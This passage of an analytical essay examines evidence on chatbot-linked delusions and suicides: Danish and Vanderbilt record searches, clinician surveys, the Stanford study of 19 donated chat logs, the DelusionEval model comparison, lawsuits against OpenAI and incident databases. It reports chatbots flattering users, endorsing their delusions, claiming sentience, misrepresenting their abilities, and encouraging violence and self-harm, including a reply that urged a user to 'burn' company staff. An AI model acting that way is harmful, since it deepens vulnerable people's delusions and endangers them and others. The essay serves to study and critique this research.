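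Counts can also rise without any rise in harm. The Danish search terms appeared more often over time, and Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that this is probably due in part to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. The same applies to a finding from Vanderbilt, where clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point out that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy. But the timing alone is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because more than half of the search period came after the release, and by then more people were using chatbots and newspapers had begun to write about AI psychosis.

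Østergaard also calls the 38 Danish patients "the tip of the iceberg". He is surely right that the search missed cases, but we can't tell from the search how many.

Keyword searches also return some patients who don't belong in the count, because a person can have delusions about AI without ever having opened a chatbot. Patients have long believed that the radio or television was talking to them, as the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous points out in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). If Bergson and colleagues had counted every Vanderbilt patient whose delusions involved AI, they would have reported 56 cases of AI psychosis instead of 28. Some of the extra 28 may have used chatbots without anyone writing it down, so the true number could lie in between.

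Better clinical notes would help with most of these problems. A researcher who finds a note containing only "uses ChatGPT" learns almost nothing from it. Shah and Morrin suggest that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, for what, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes similar topics, including the patient's attachment to the chatbot and grasp of reality. If clinicians asked every patient, researchers could compare those who came to harm with those who did not. They would also have to expect a jump in recorded cases when the questions were introduced.

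Torous doubts that there are many cases. He specialises in treating psychosis, and when he read about AI psychosis in the news he expected a wave of patients, which never came. He says that psychiatrists generally are not seeing people arrive at hospital saying "AI caused this". Patients' own accounts are a poor test, because people with delusions seldom complain of them, and nobody followed it up when the Danish student did mention ChatGPT. But his experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt figures. Twenty-eight patients in more than three years, at a centre with over 200,000 mental health patients, is few enough that many psychiatrists would not have seen one.

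### Surveys of clinicians

Surveys can reach clinicians at many more hospitals and practices. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* gives the results of one that 1,242 US psychologists completed in April 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, the association invited 22,455 people from state licensing lists and its own membership database, and sent up to five reminders. Only 6.3% of those eligible completed the survey. Psychologists who were worried about a patient may have been more likely to respond, but so may those who are enthusiastic about AI, and it is hard to guess which effect was larger.

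The survey's figures of 36% for dependency and 15% for distorted thinking or delusions are shares of a subset of the 1,242 psychologists. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* gives the dependency figure for psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship. The association's release introduces its figures on benefits and harms by referring to psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, but does not give the size of that group. The 15% is therefore at most 186 psychologists, and probably fewer. It also covers more than delusions, because psychologists use "distorted thinking" for ordinary habits such as always expecting the worst.

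Most importantly, the survey counts psychologists rather than patients, so a psychologist with ten deluded patients adds no more to the total than a psychologist with one. The percentage also depends on how many patients each psychologist sees. If each psychologist in the group had 20 patients in ongoing conversations with chatbots, and one such patient in 120 became deluded, about 15% of the psychologists would have at least one case. The percentage would be about the same if each had only five such patients and one in 30 became deluded, and the survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

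Questions about opinions produced much higher numbers. Nearly all the psychologists (97%) agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but they could agree without having seen this happen. The survey also recorded benefits. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated by one, though feeling validated may be part of the problem for a patient with delusions.

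The Society of Digital Psychiatry ran a much smaller survey in January and February 2026 and received 97 submissions. It asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms a chatbot or other AI had influenced, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes the same 31 as clinicians who have encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, which a patient can do without any change in beliefs or symptoms. The results also count patients whom the respondent knew of only through a close colleague, so four members at one clinic could all say yes because of the same person. The respondents were a small, self-selected group of clinicians already interested in digital psychiatry, so the figure of one in three is of little use as a measure of harm.

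Psychiatrists are more likely than psychologists to treat acute psychosis, and more than 2,000 of them answered a survey by the American Psychiatric Association in early 2026. *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) covers their own use of AI, their expectations and the regulations they support, but it gives no count of patients who had come to harm.

The New York Times gathered accounts less formally, from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and most of the accounts were negative. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises the results. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento gave one of the more informative accounts because she reported how many people she had evaluated as well as how many cases she had seen. In the previous year she had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges,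 and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. Forensic psychiatrists see an unusual group of patients, so this proportion cannot be applied to other groups.

Some of the patients in the Times's inquiry also appear in other reports. A Vanderbilt psychologist described seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, and several of them are probably among the 28 that Bergson and colleagues found in the same hospital's records. Another clinician's patient, a health professional with delusions about her dead brother, is almost certainly Ms. A, whom Pierre and colleagues had already described in a journal. One patient may also see an emergency doctor, a ward psychiatrist and a therapist, who could each truthfully answer yes to the same survey.

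A survey could come closer to counting patients if each clinician reported how many people they had seen in the past month, how many of those they had asked about chatbots, and how many had come to harm. Recording each affected patient's age, sex and hospital would reveal most duplicates, but in a small town those details might also identify someone.

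## Donated chat logs

Relatives seldom see the messages, and clinicians see them only when a patient shares them. A chat log records the exact words of both sides, so researchers have begun asking people who came to harm to donate theirs. Most of the published findings come from one set of 19 logs, whose donors a Stanford-led team recruited between September 2025 and January 2026.

### From account to dataset

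A donor starts by downloading a copy of their account's history. ChatGPT's official export is a data file that includes the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. Some donors instead save their conversations as PDF or Word files, which usually have neither. Eight of the 19 did so, and nobody can tell from their files which model they used. (The text of the paper puts this number at nine, but its own table gives eight.)

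Moore and colleagues collected some chat logs through an online survey that their university's ethics board had approved. They advertised it on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth, and asked for volunteers for research on whether chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. The group's current recruitment page, SPIRALS, includes the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Heavy users who feel fine have little reason to respond. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details with the donors' consent before the researchers saw them. Journalists referred a few more donors after looking into their stories.

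The researchers then used a program to find names, email addresses and phone numbers in the logs, and replaced them with invented ones. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply. To get a single sequence of messages, Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, normally the one the user was on last. They also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can affect the replies. These omissions can change how a conversation appears. For example, if a user kept asking for new replies until ChatGPT agreed with them, the cleaned log would include the reply that agreed but not the earlier ones.

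The team will not release the logs in full, so outsiders can check its code but not how it interpreted the messages. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, says that collecting transcripts from individual users is slow, costly and limited to small groups. Five months of recruitment produced 19 usable logs, which is consistent with that description.

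### What the 19 logs contain

The logs vary widely in size. One donor's log has 121,415 messages, 31% of the total. Five donors sent a single conversation each, the shortest with 125 messages. About half the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involve the idea that the AI is sentient. One user came to believe they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

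Five of the researchers read samples from every log and three logs in full, and the team drafted 53 codes for what they found. After three rounds of testing, the team cut these to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 for how well each code fitted. The cut-off for a match was 7 for most codes, but 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and a few others, to reduce false alarms.

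The validation sample had 560 messages, 20 for each code, of which the model had flagged 10 and the other 10 were chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model's agreement with the researchers (kappa 0.566) was nearly as high as their agreement with each other (0.613). But the researchers often disagreed, even though they had written the codes.

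The model's errors also went mostly one way. It wrongly flagged 116 of the 560 messages and missed only eight. Among the 280 messages chosen at random, it flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, some of them by a lot:

| Code | Average share of messages | Flagged messages that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of users' messages | 8 of 12 |
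| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbots' messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbots' messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbots' messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% of chatbots' messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbots' messages | 5 of 14 |

The figure for sentience is the most reliable of these, and the figure for grand significance is among the least reliable. The figure for delusions in users' messages could be too high or too low, because the humans also found delusions in two of the eight messages that the model had not flagged. All the percentages are averages of the donors' individual rates, so the donor with 125 messages counts as much as the donor with 121,415.

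Moore and colleagues also measured how long conversations continued after certain messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but the analysis did not account for some donors having longer conversations than others. The median conversation was 196 messages long for one donor and six for another. If romantic messages were most common among the donors with the longest conversations, the same result would appear even if those messages did not prolong conversations.

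### Replies to violent and suicidal messages

The study's most widely quoted finding is that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases. Of about 181,000 user messages, the model flagged 81 as suicidal and 133 as violent. Two researchers checked each flagged message by hand and confirmed 69 of the suicidal messages and 82 of the violent ones. They then recorded what the chatbot did within the next three messages.

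After violent messages, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases (about 28 of the 82) and discouraged it in 16.7% (about 14). The rate for encouraging violence is 17% in the paper's text, but 33.3% in its figure and in the researchers' own summary. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven of the 69).

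These numbers are small, and a few donors sent many of the messages. Only two donors sent five or more violent messages, and three sent five or more suicidal ones. If a user sent two violent messages in quick succession, a single reply could count twice. The researchers checked all the users' messages but not all the replies. In the validation sample, humans confirmed only three of the 10 messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, and three of the 10 flagged as facilitating self-harm. The labels are probably more accurate for replies right after a confirmed threat than in the logs as a whole, but nobody has measured by how much.

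Some of the replies are bad enough to matter even if they are rare. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company who, he believed, had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. The logs show that a widely used chatbot wrote such things to people in crisis, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it did so.

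### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the labels from the same 19 logs to test whether chatbots only echo their users' delusions or also contribute to them. They fitted two statistical models to the sequence of messages. The model in which a delusional chatbot message could make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional fitted much better than the model without that effect.

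In that model, users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded by half within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, and it took about two and a half turns to fade by half. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off a delusional exchange and the chatbot keeps it going.

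I would put this more cautiously, as the paper does in its limitations. Delusional messages from one side may predict delusional messages from the other without causing them, since a worsening mood or a change of topic could make both sides more delusional in turn. The labelling may also add to the pattern. Gemini labelled each message with the three previous ones as context, so a delusional reply could have made it more likely to flag the messages that followed.

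### Why comparison logs matter

Moore and colleagues dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. This was reasonable for a study of delusional spirals, but it means the study cannot show how such spirals differ from ordinary heavy use. For example, all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but that result is partly due to how the researchers chose the logs. Moore and colleagues state that their codes describe these conversations and cannot be used to distinguish them from others.

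Affirmation is the most common code in the study, appearing in 65% of messages, but it can be harmless. In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the same codes, a chatbot gets the top score for affirmation by congratulating someone on 30 days of sobriety. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether 65% is unusual.

The Human Line's founder, Etienne Brisson, told Harrison Dupré, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that the study's findings are consistent with the 350 cases his group had then received. Many of the logs came through his group, so this is not independent confirmation.

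Collecting logs from ordinary users is feasible. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants donated 187,093 conversations, about 244 each, close to the average of 250 in the Stanford collection. They also filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, and 195 scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms.

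These 195 people had more conversations about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%), and in the conversations that the researchers examined more closely, they sought support about twice as often. ChatGPT's overall scores for sycophancy were almost identical in the two groups, and it suggested professional help at nearly the same rate (16.9% against 16.0%). Sehgal and colleagues could not have found either similarity with logs from the 195 alone. But their questionnaire did not cover delusions, and they did not check their automated labels against human judgment, so their data cannot simply be used as the missing comparison for the 19.

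A better comparison group would be people who used the same models in the same months for as many hours and came to no harm. If chatbots also claimed to be sentient in 20% of their messages to those people, such claims would do little to explain why the 19 became delusional. If the figure were 2%, the claims would be a promising warning sign, although users who already believed the chatbot was sentient might be prompting them.

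In the meantime, researchers could use the existing logs to compare each donor's conversations before and during the spiral, which would take less work. The published percentages average over the whole log. The dated logs cover between 346 and 1,006 days, which in most cases probably includes months of ordinary use.

### What a log leaves out

Even a complete export covers only one account, so it leaves out conversations with other chatbots. It records sleep, drugs, a bereavement or a lost job only if the user mentioned them. Chats deleted before the export are missing too, and users ashamed of what they wrote may have deleted the most important ones. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for their donors, so a psychiatrist could not tell from the data which of the 19 had been psychotic.

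A log also records what people wrote, which is not always what they believed. The team revised the coding model's instructions many times to get it to separate role-play from sincere statements. One donor began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. At some point the donor began to mean the same kind of sentence sincerely, and the text alone may not show where. An interviewer can at least ask, which is one reason the interviews by Yang and colleagues, who spoke to many of the same people, are a useful complement.

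Donated logs also often omit much of what shaped the chatbot's replies, which can include the exact model version, the company's system instructions and the memories the product had saved about the user.

### Replaying old conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* puts the donated logs to a different use. Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' transcripts and tested how other models would have replied. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and scored that reply on 16 of the codes. They then discarded it and moved on to the user's next message, with the original chatbot's replies still in place. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched each code, for some of the models they tested:

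| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 14.9 | 37.4 |

The models differ greatly, in ways that broadly match what Nicholls and colleagues found with their simulated user, Lee. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 did far better than either. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably safer. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

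GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when it had only the excerpt, and in 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages that came before it. A company that tests its chatbot on short conversations could therefore miss many of these failures.

The first row of the table is an unfair baseline because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved in these ways, so almost any fresh reply would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. Some of that drop is due to the selection, and some may be due to the missing system instructions and memories, or to a different version of GPT-4o. If so, the test understates how often the models behave this way in the actual products.

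The test could also overstate the problem, because a model that would have objected at the fifth message has to continue a conversation in which GPT-4o never objected. Replacing names left some odd phrases, such as a family holiday on "a Angela Crane cruise", which might let a model recognize that it is being tested. The results on violence and self-harm are based on excerpts from four to six people per code. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, did the scoring, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. I doubt this explains a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.4 and Grok, but repeating the scoring with another company's model would be an easy check.

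For the codes about harm, the paper counted a score of 5 as a match, while the first study used 9, so the percentages for those codes are not comparable across the two papers. The paper also contradicts itself by promising reviewed excerpts to researchers who sign an agreement while listing as a limitation that it releases no evaluation data.

### Linking logs to treatment records

None of these studies can connect what a person wrote with a diagnosis or the date when an illness began. Psychiatrists at UCSF and researchers at Stanford have planned one that could. They will compare patients' chat logs with the same patients' mental health history and treatment records (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). UCSF (2026) announced the study in January and expected it to start later that year. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

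With treatment records, the researchers could see whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms. If they also recruit patients who use chatbots without trouble, they will have part of the comparison group that the 19 logs lack. They will still miss people who never reach a clinic, and paranoid patients may be the least willing to share their private conversations.

Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents. In the one comparable attempt, Sehgal and colleagues had little success predicting from language alone which of their donors had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Given one donor above that threshold and one below it, their best model would have correctly picked the one above about 59% of the time, compared with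 50% for guessing. Roughly two in three of the people it flagged were below the threshold, and it missed about half of those above it. An acute psychotic episode may well leave clearer traces than two weeks of low mood, but a company that scanned millions of accounts would need a far lower rate of false alarms.

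## News stories, lawsuits and incident databases

Some families take a chat log to a reporter or a lawyer instead of a researcher, and most publicly known cases came to light this way. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had drawn him into dark conversations about philosophy. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Lebanese police began examining the boy's devices, but the family heard nothing for three months. The father eventually found American lawyers, including Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which represents people allegedly harmed by technology companies in lawsuits against those companies.

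On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced his suit and two others in a press release with links to the complaints. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reported the news on a South African trade site the same day, in nearly the same words. On 1 December, KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, a longer story that included an interview with the father. Focal News, a local site, published an unsigned article that day with many of the same details.

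A search for the case would find at least four pages, but most of their content comes from the father and his lawyers. Both December articles repeat the father's count that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. According to the suit, the boy had mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, so some of those words would have come up anyway. Interpreting the count requires knowing how long the sessions were and how many of the 32 uses the boy typed himself, which only the chat log can show.

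Other cases become public without a lawyer. In Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), relatives and friends described people in crisis, and some gave the reporters screenshots. The reporters showed these to Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, who thought the chatbot was making the delusions worse. They also sent OpenAI detailed questions and received a short general statement. This is much more checking than a reprinted press release gets. But relatives had chosen the screenshots, and a psychiatrist can judge the chatbot's replies from them better than she can judge the illness of someone she has never met.

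### A review of 71 news articles

The most systematic study of this coverage is *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung et al., 2026), by a team from McGill University and the Université de Montréal. The team searched Google News and looked at the first 100 results for each query. They screened 214 articles and kept 71 that described a specific case in English or French. Two coders filled in a form for each article and settled their differences by discussion. The team then grouped articles about the same event, which left 36 cases. They did not try to verify any of the accounts.

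| What the coders recorded | Articles |
|---|---|
| Outcome was death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Outcome was psychiatric hospitalization | 12 of 61 |
| Evidence was chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Evidence was family testimony | 8 of 61 |
| Evidence was police or medical documents | 1 of 61 |
| Article used "alleged" for the chatbot's role | 33 of 61 |
| Article used "caused" | 5 of 61 |
| Article acknowledged other explanations | 4 of 71 |
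| Article mentioned a lawsuit | 42 of 45 |
| Article gave a helpline or similar resource | 18 of 71 |

The totals differ because the coders left some fields blank, which matters most for lawsuits. The published share of articles mentioning legal action is 93%, but that excludes 26 articles with no entry in that field. If the coders left the field blank when an article mentioned no legal action, the true share is 59%. Either way, lawsuits account for much of the coverage. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because a lawsuit gives a journalist a ready-made story, people to name and documents to quote.

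The 34 articles with chat logs or screenshots are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A reporter can quote a log from a complaint without having seen the rest of it, and the plaintiff's lawyers will have picked the passages. Only four of the 71 articles balanced this by acknowledging any explanation besides the chatbot, although twelve explicitly reported that the person had an earlier mental health condition. At least eight articles therefore seem to have mentioned an earlier condition without considering that it might explain what happened.

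The review also covers only about four months of news. Its search went back to November 2022, but the articles it found date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026, probably because Google News favours recent stories. During those months, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on a single day, 6 November 2025. A search in a quieter period might have found fewer deaths and lawsuits.

### Counting articles as people

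The review covers 36 cases. Its abstract gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", or 57.4%, but the methods section makes clear that the 61 are articles, so a death that many outlets covered is counted once for each article.

Suppose six people come to harm. One dies by suicide, his parents sue, and ten outlets each publish an article about the suit. The other five people are hospitalized, and each gets one article. Ten of the 15 articles (67%) are about a suicide, but only one of the six people (17%) died. If five more outlets then cover a hearing in the lawsuit, the share rises to 75%, although nobody else has come to harm.

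The same problem affects every percentage in the review, including those for age, sex and chatbot. For example, 19 of 21 articles about minors describe a death. This could be because the press ignores teenagers who survive, or because a few families' lawsuits produced most of the articles. The published totals are consistent with almost any number of suicides among the 36 people. The full dataset is in an appendix, so someone could recount the results with each person entered once.

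A later medical review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), creates similar confusion by describing 35 publications as "35 clinical cases". Case 1 is Ms. A, the woman who believed she was talking to her dead brother. Case 8 is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, Case 9 is a conceptual article about adolescents, and Case 11 is the whole group of 38 Danish patients. Case 13 is the review by Chung and colleagues, which includes 36 media cases. A statement such as "across cases, sleep disturbance was common" means very little when a case can be one person, a large group or an article that describes no specific person.

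### What lawsuits add

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, including one by Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who helped found the Human Line's support group. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) approved joint handling of the California cases, by then 12, on 3 February. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the state's Judicial Council then brought the cases together in San Francisco.

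By 1 December 2026 there were 33 suits against OpenAI, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would free the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The growth from eight suits to 33 in about a year is poor evidence that harm is increasing, because lawyers take months to prepare a suit, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were already looking into dozens of further claims in November 2025.

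A complaint is usually a set of allegations signed by a lawyer, though readers sometimes mistake it for sworn evidence. Sworn evidence comes later, when witnesses answer both sides' questions under oath. The lawyers expected the first eight cases to need such testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. This questioning would test a family's account far more thoroughly than any newspaper or reporting form can. But many suits settle before trial, and then the testimony may never become public.

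A lawsuit also gives the company a reason to respond in detail. The Raines' complaint quoted from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that these quotations were "selective portions" and announced that it had filed the transcripts with the court under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to the company, Adam had also told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he started using it.

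A story based only on the complaint would leave out these facts, but they don't settle the case in OpenAI's favour. A hundred referrals to help would look reassuring in a log of 1,000 messages and much less so in one of 50,000, and what ChatGPT wrote between those referrals matters more than their number. Both sides have read the same log and drawn opposite conclusions, so an independent reader would need the full log.

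Courts can also release logs that nobody would have donated. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, in federal cases separate from the 33 in San Francisco. OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a judge ordered them to be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. Mother Jones had already published excerpts, relying partly on unnamed sources, and anyone can check these against the log once it is public.

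A judge in a copyright case went much further and compelled OpenAI to give newspaper companies 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A collection like that could supply the comparison group that the 19 donated logs lack. But a protective order restricts what the newspapers can do with the logs, and the families' lawyers would have to convince their own judge that they need a similar collection.

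### How lawsuits select and frame cases

A lawsuit requires a serious injury, a relative or survivor willing to go public, and a lawyer who thinks the case can win. Five of the first eight suits against OpenAI concern deaths, whereas only four of the 185 screened reports to the Human Line Project described a death by suicide. Someone whose only harm is dependence on a chatbot has little to sue over, so lawsuits provide even less evidence about dependence than the Human Line's reports do.

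The lawyers' interests narrow the selection further. Two organisations, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought seven of the first eight suits, and both had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI. All eight concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o was unusually harmful, but lawyers who had built a case against one model would also look for more clients who had used it.

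To have suits from several counties handled together in California, lawyers must show that the suits share important questions of fact or law, which gives them a reason to make the cases look alike. Their petition plays down the differences and attributes to all eight people harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", which is not a diagnosis in any psychiatric manual. A researcher who coded symptoms from the petition would record delusions in every case, including those of the two teenagers who died. The petition also contains plain mistakes. It gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and lists wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden, who is alive and suing on her own behalf.

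Product liability law also favours explanations that blame the product's design, because a plaintiff has to show that the product was defective. The petition therefore blames ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. Bereavement, drugs or earlier illness would help the defence, so plaintiffs have no reason to dwell on them. The emphasis on design can carry over into the news. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* summarises a mother's suit as alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, apparently writing about the same suit, reports the parent's claim that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent the death. A coder could easily put the two articles in different categories, because the first describes the chatbot as causing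 a suicide and the second as failing to prevent one.

Counting lawsuits instead of articles removes only some of the duplication. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over one event. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A bank that manages his mother's estate sued in state court. About three weeks later Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, where a judge has allowed the case to proceed. Both suits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, but the one from his estate presents him as a victim.

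Suits by governments can overlap even more. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states had prepared with the same outside lawyers. An allegation that appears in all eight complaints is still only one piece of evidence.

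### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

Two public databases collect news reports about all kinds of harm from AI, including car crashes and fraud. Researchers and officials use these databases to look for trends, so it matters what each entry represents.

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, where it waits in a queue until a human editor either attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. The database separates reports from incidents, much as Chung and colleagues separated articles from cases, so ten articles about one lawsuit can be grouped under a single incident.

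A single incident in the database can cover several people. Incident 1106, "Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users", includes Futurism's article and three other reports. The Futurism article alone describes roughly ten people, including a man who became homeless and a woman with schizophrenia who stopped taking her medication. A count of incidents would treat all of them as one case, while a teenager whose parents sued might have his own entry. Such a count gives too little weight to people who share an entry, whereas the media review gives too much to famous cases.

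The word "allegedly" is appropriate because the editors work from published articles, not from logs or medical records. They can check that an article exists and belongs in the database, but they rely on the reporter for its accuracy.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Software gathers news articles and groups those that seem to be about the same event. A language model then writes a summary, classifies the event as an "incident" (AI led to harm) or a "hazard" (it could have), and adds an explanation of the classification. The site labels these texts as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as the OECD's official views.

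One OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, covers news of the Danish search of psychiatric records. According to its summary, a study of 54,000 patients found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The explanation for the entry's label makes the stronger claim that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers made no such claim about cause. The mention of suicides probably comes from lawsuits that were also in the news coverage.

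A better language model would avoid some of these errors, but the definition of an incident is also part of the problem. An event counts only if AI "directly or indirectly led to" the harm, so applying the label, like applying the term "AI-induced", requires a judgment about causation. That judgment is usually easy when a self-driving car hits a wall, but a news article about someone who became psychotic rarely contains enough information to support it.

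Another entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents*, summarises general coverage of suicide, homicide and "AI-induced psychosis" rather than a particular event. The monitor still classes it as one incident and lists death among its harms. If the monitor also has entries for the individual deaths, a search for fatal incidents would count those deaths twice.

Both databases would be more useful to researchers if each entry gave the number of people it describes and the original source of the account, such as an interview, a complaint or a study. Anyone could then see when 20 articles are all based on one complaint.

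## Checking whether a report is true

Tracing 20 articles back to one complaint doesn't show whether the complaint is accurate. A report contains several claims, which need different kinds of evidence. For example, a death certificate can establish that a man died, but not what ChatGPT wrote to him.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person exist? | A call with them, a court filing in their name | Many reports are anonymous |
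| Did the harm happen? | Death certificate, arrest record, dismissal letter, hospital bill | Isolation and dependence leave little paperwork |
| Did the conversation happen as shown? | Chat log | Most people see only excerpts |
| How long and intense was the use? | Times of messages in a full log | Copied text usually has no times |
| Is there a diagnosis? | Notes by a clinician who examined the person | A log cannot supply one |

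Confirming that a report is true doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the harm. It is unclear whether GPT-4o made the man who took psilocybin and then talked to it intensively worse, though hardly anything else about his case is in doubt.

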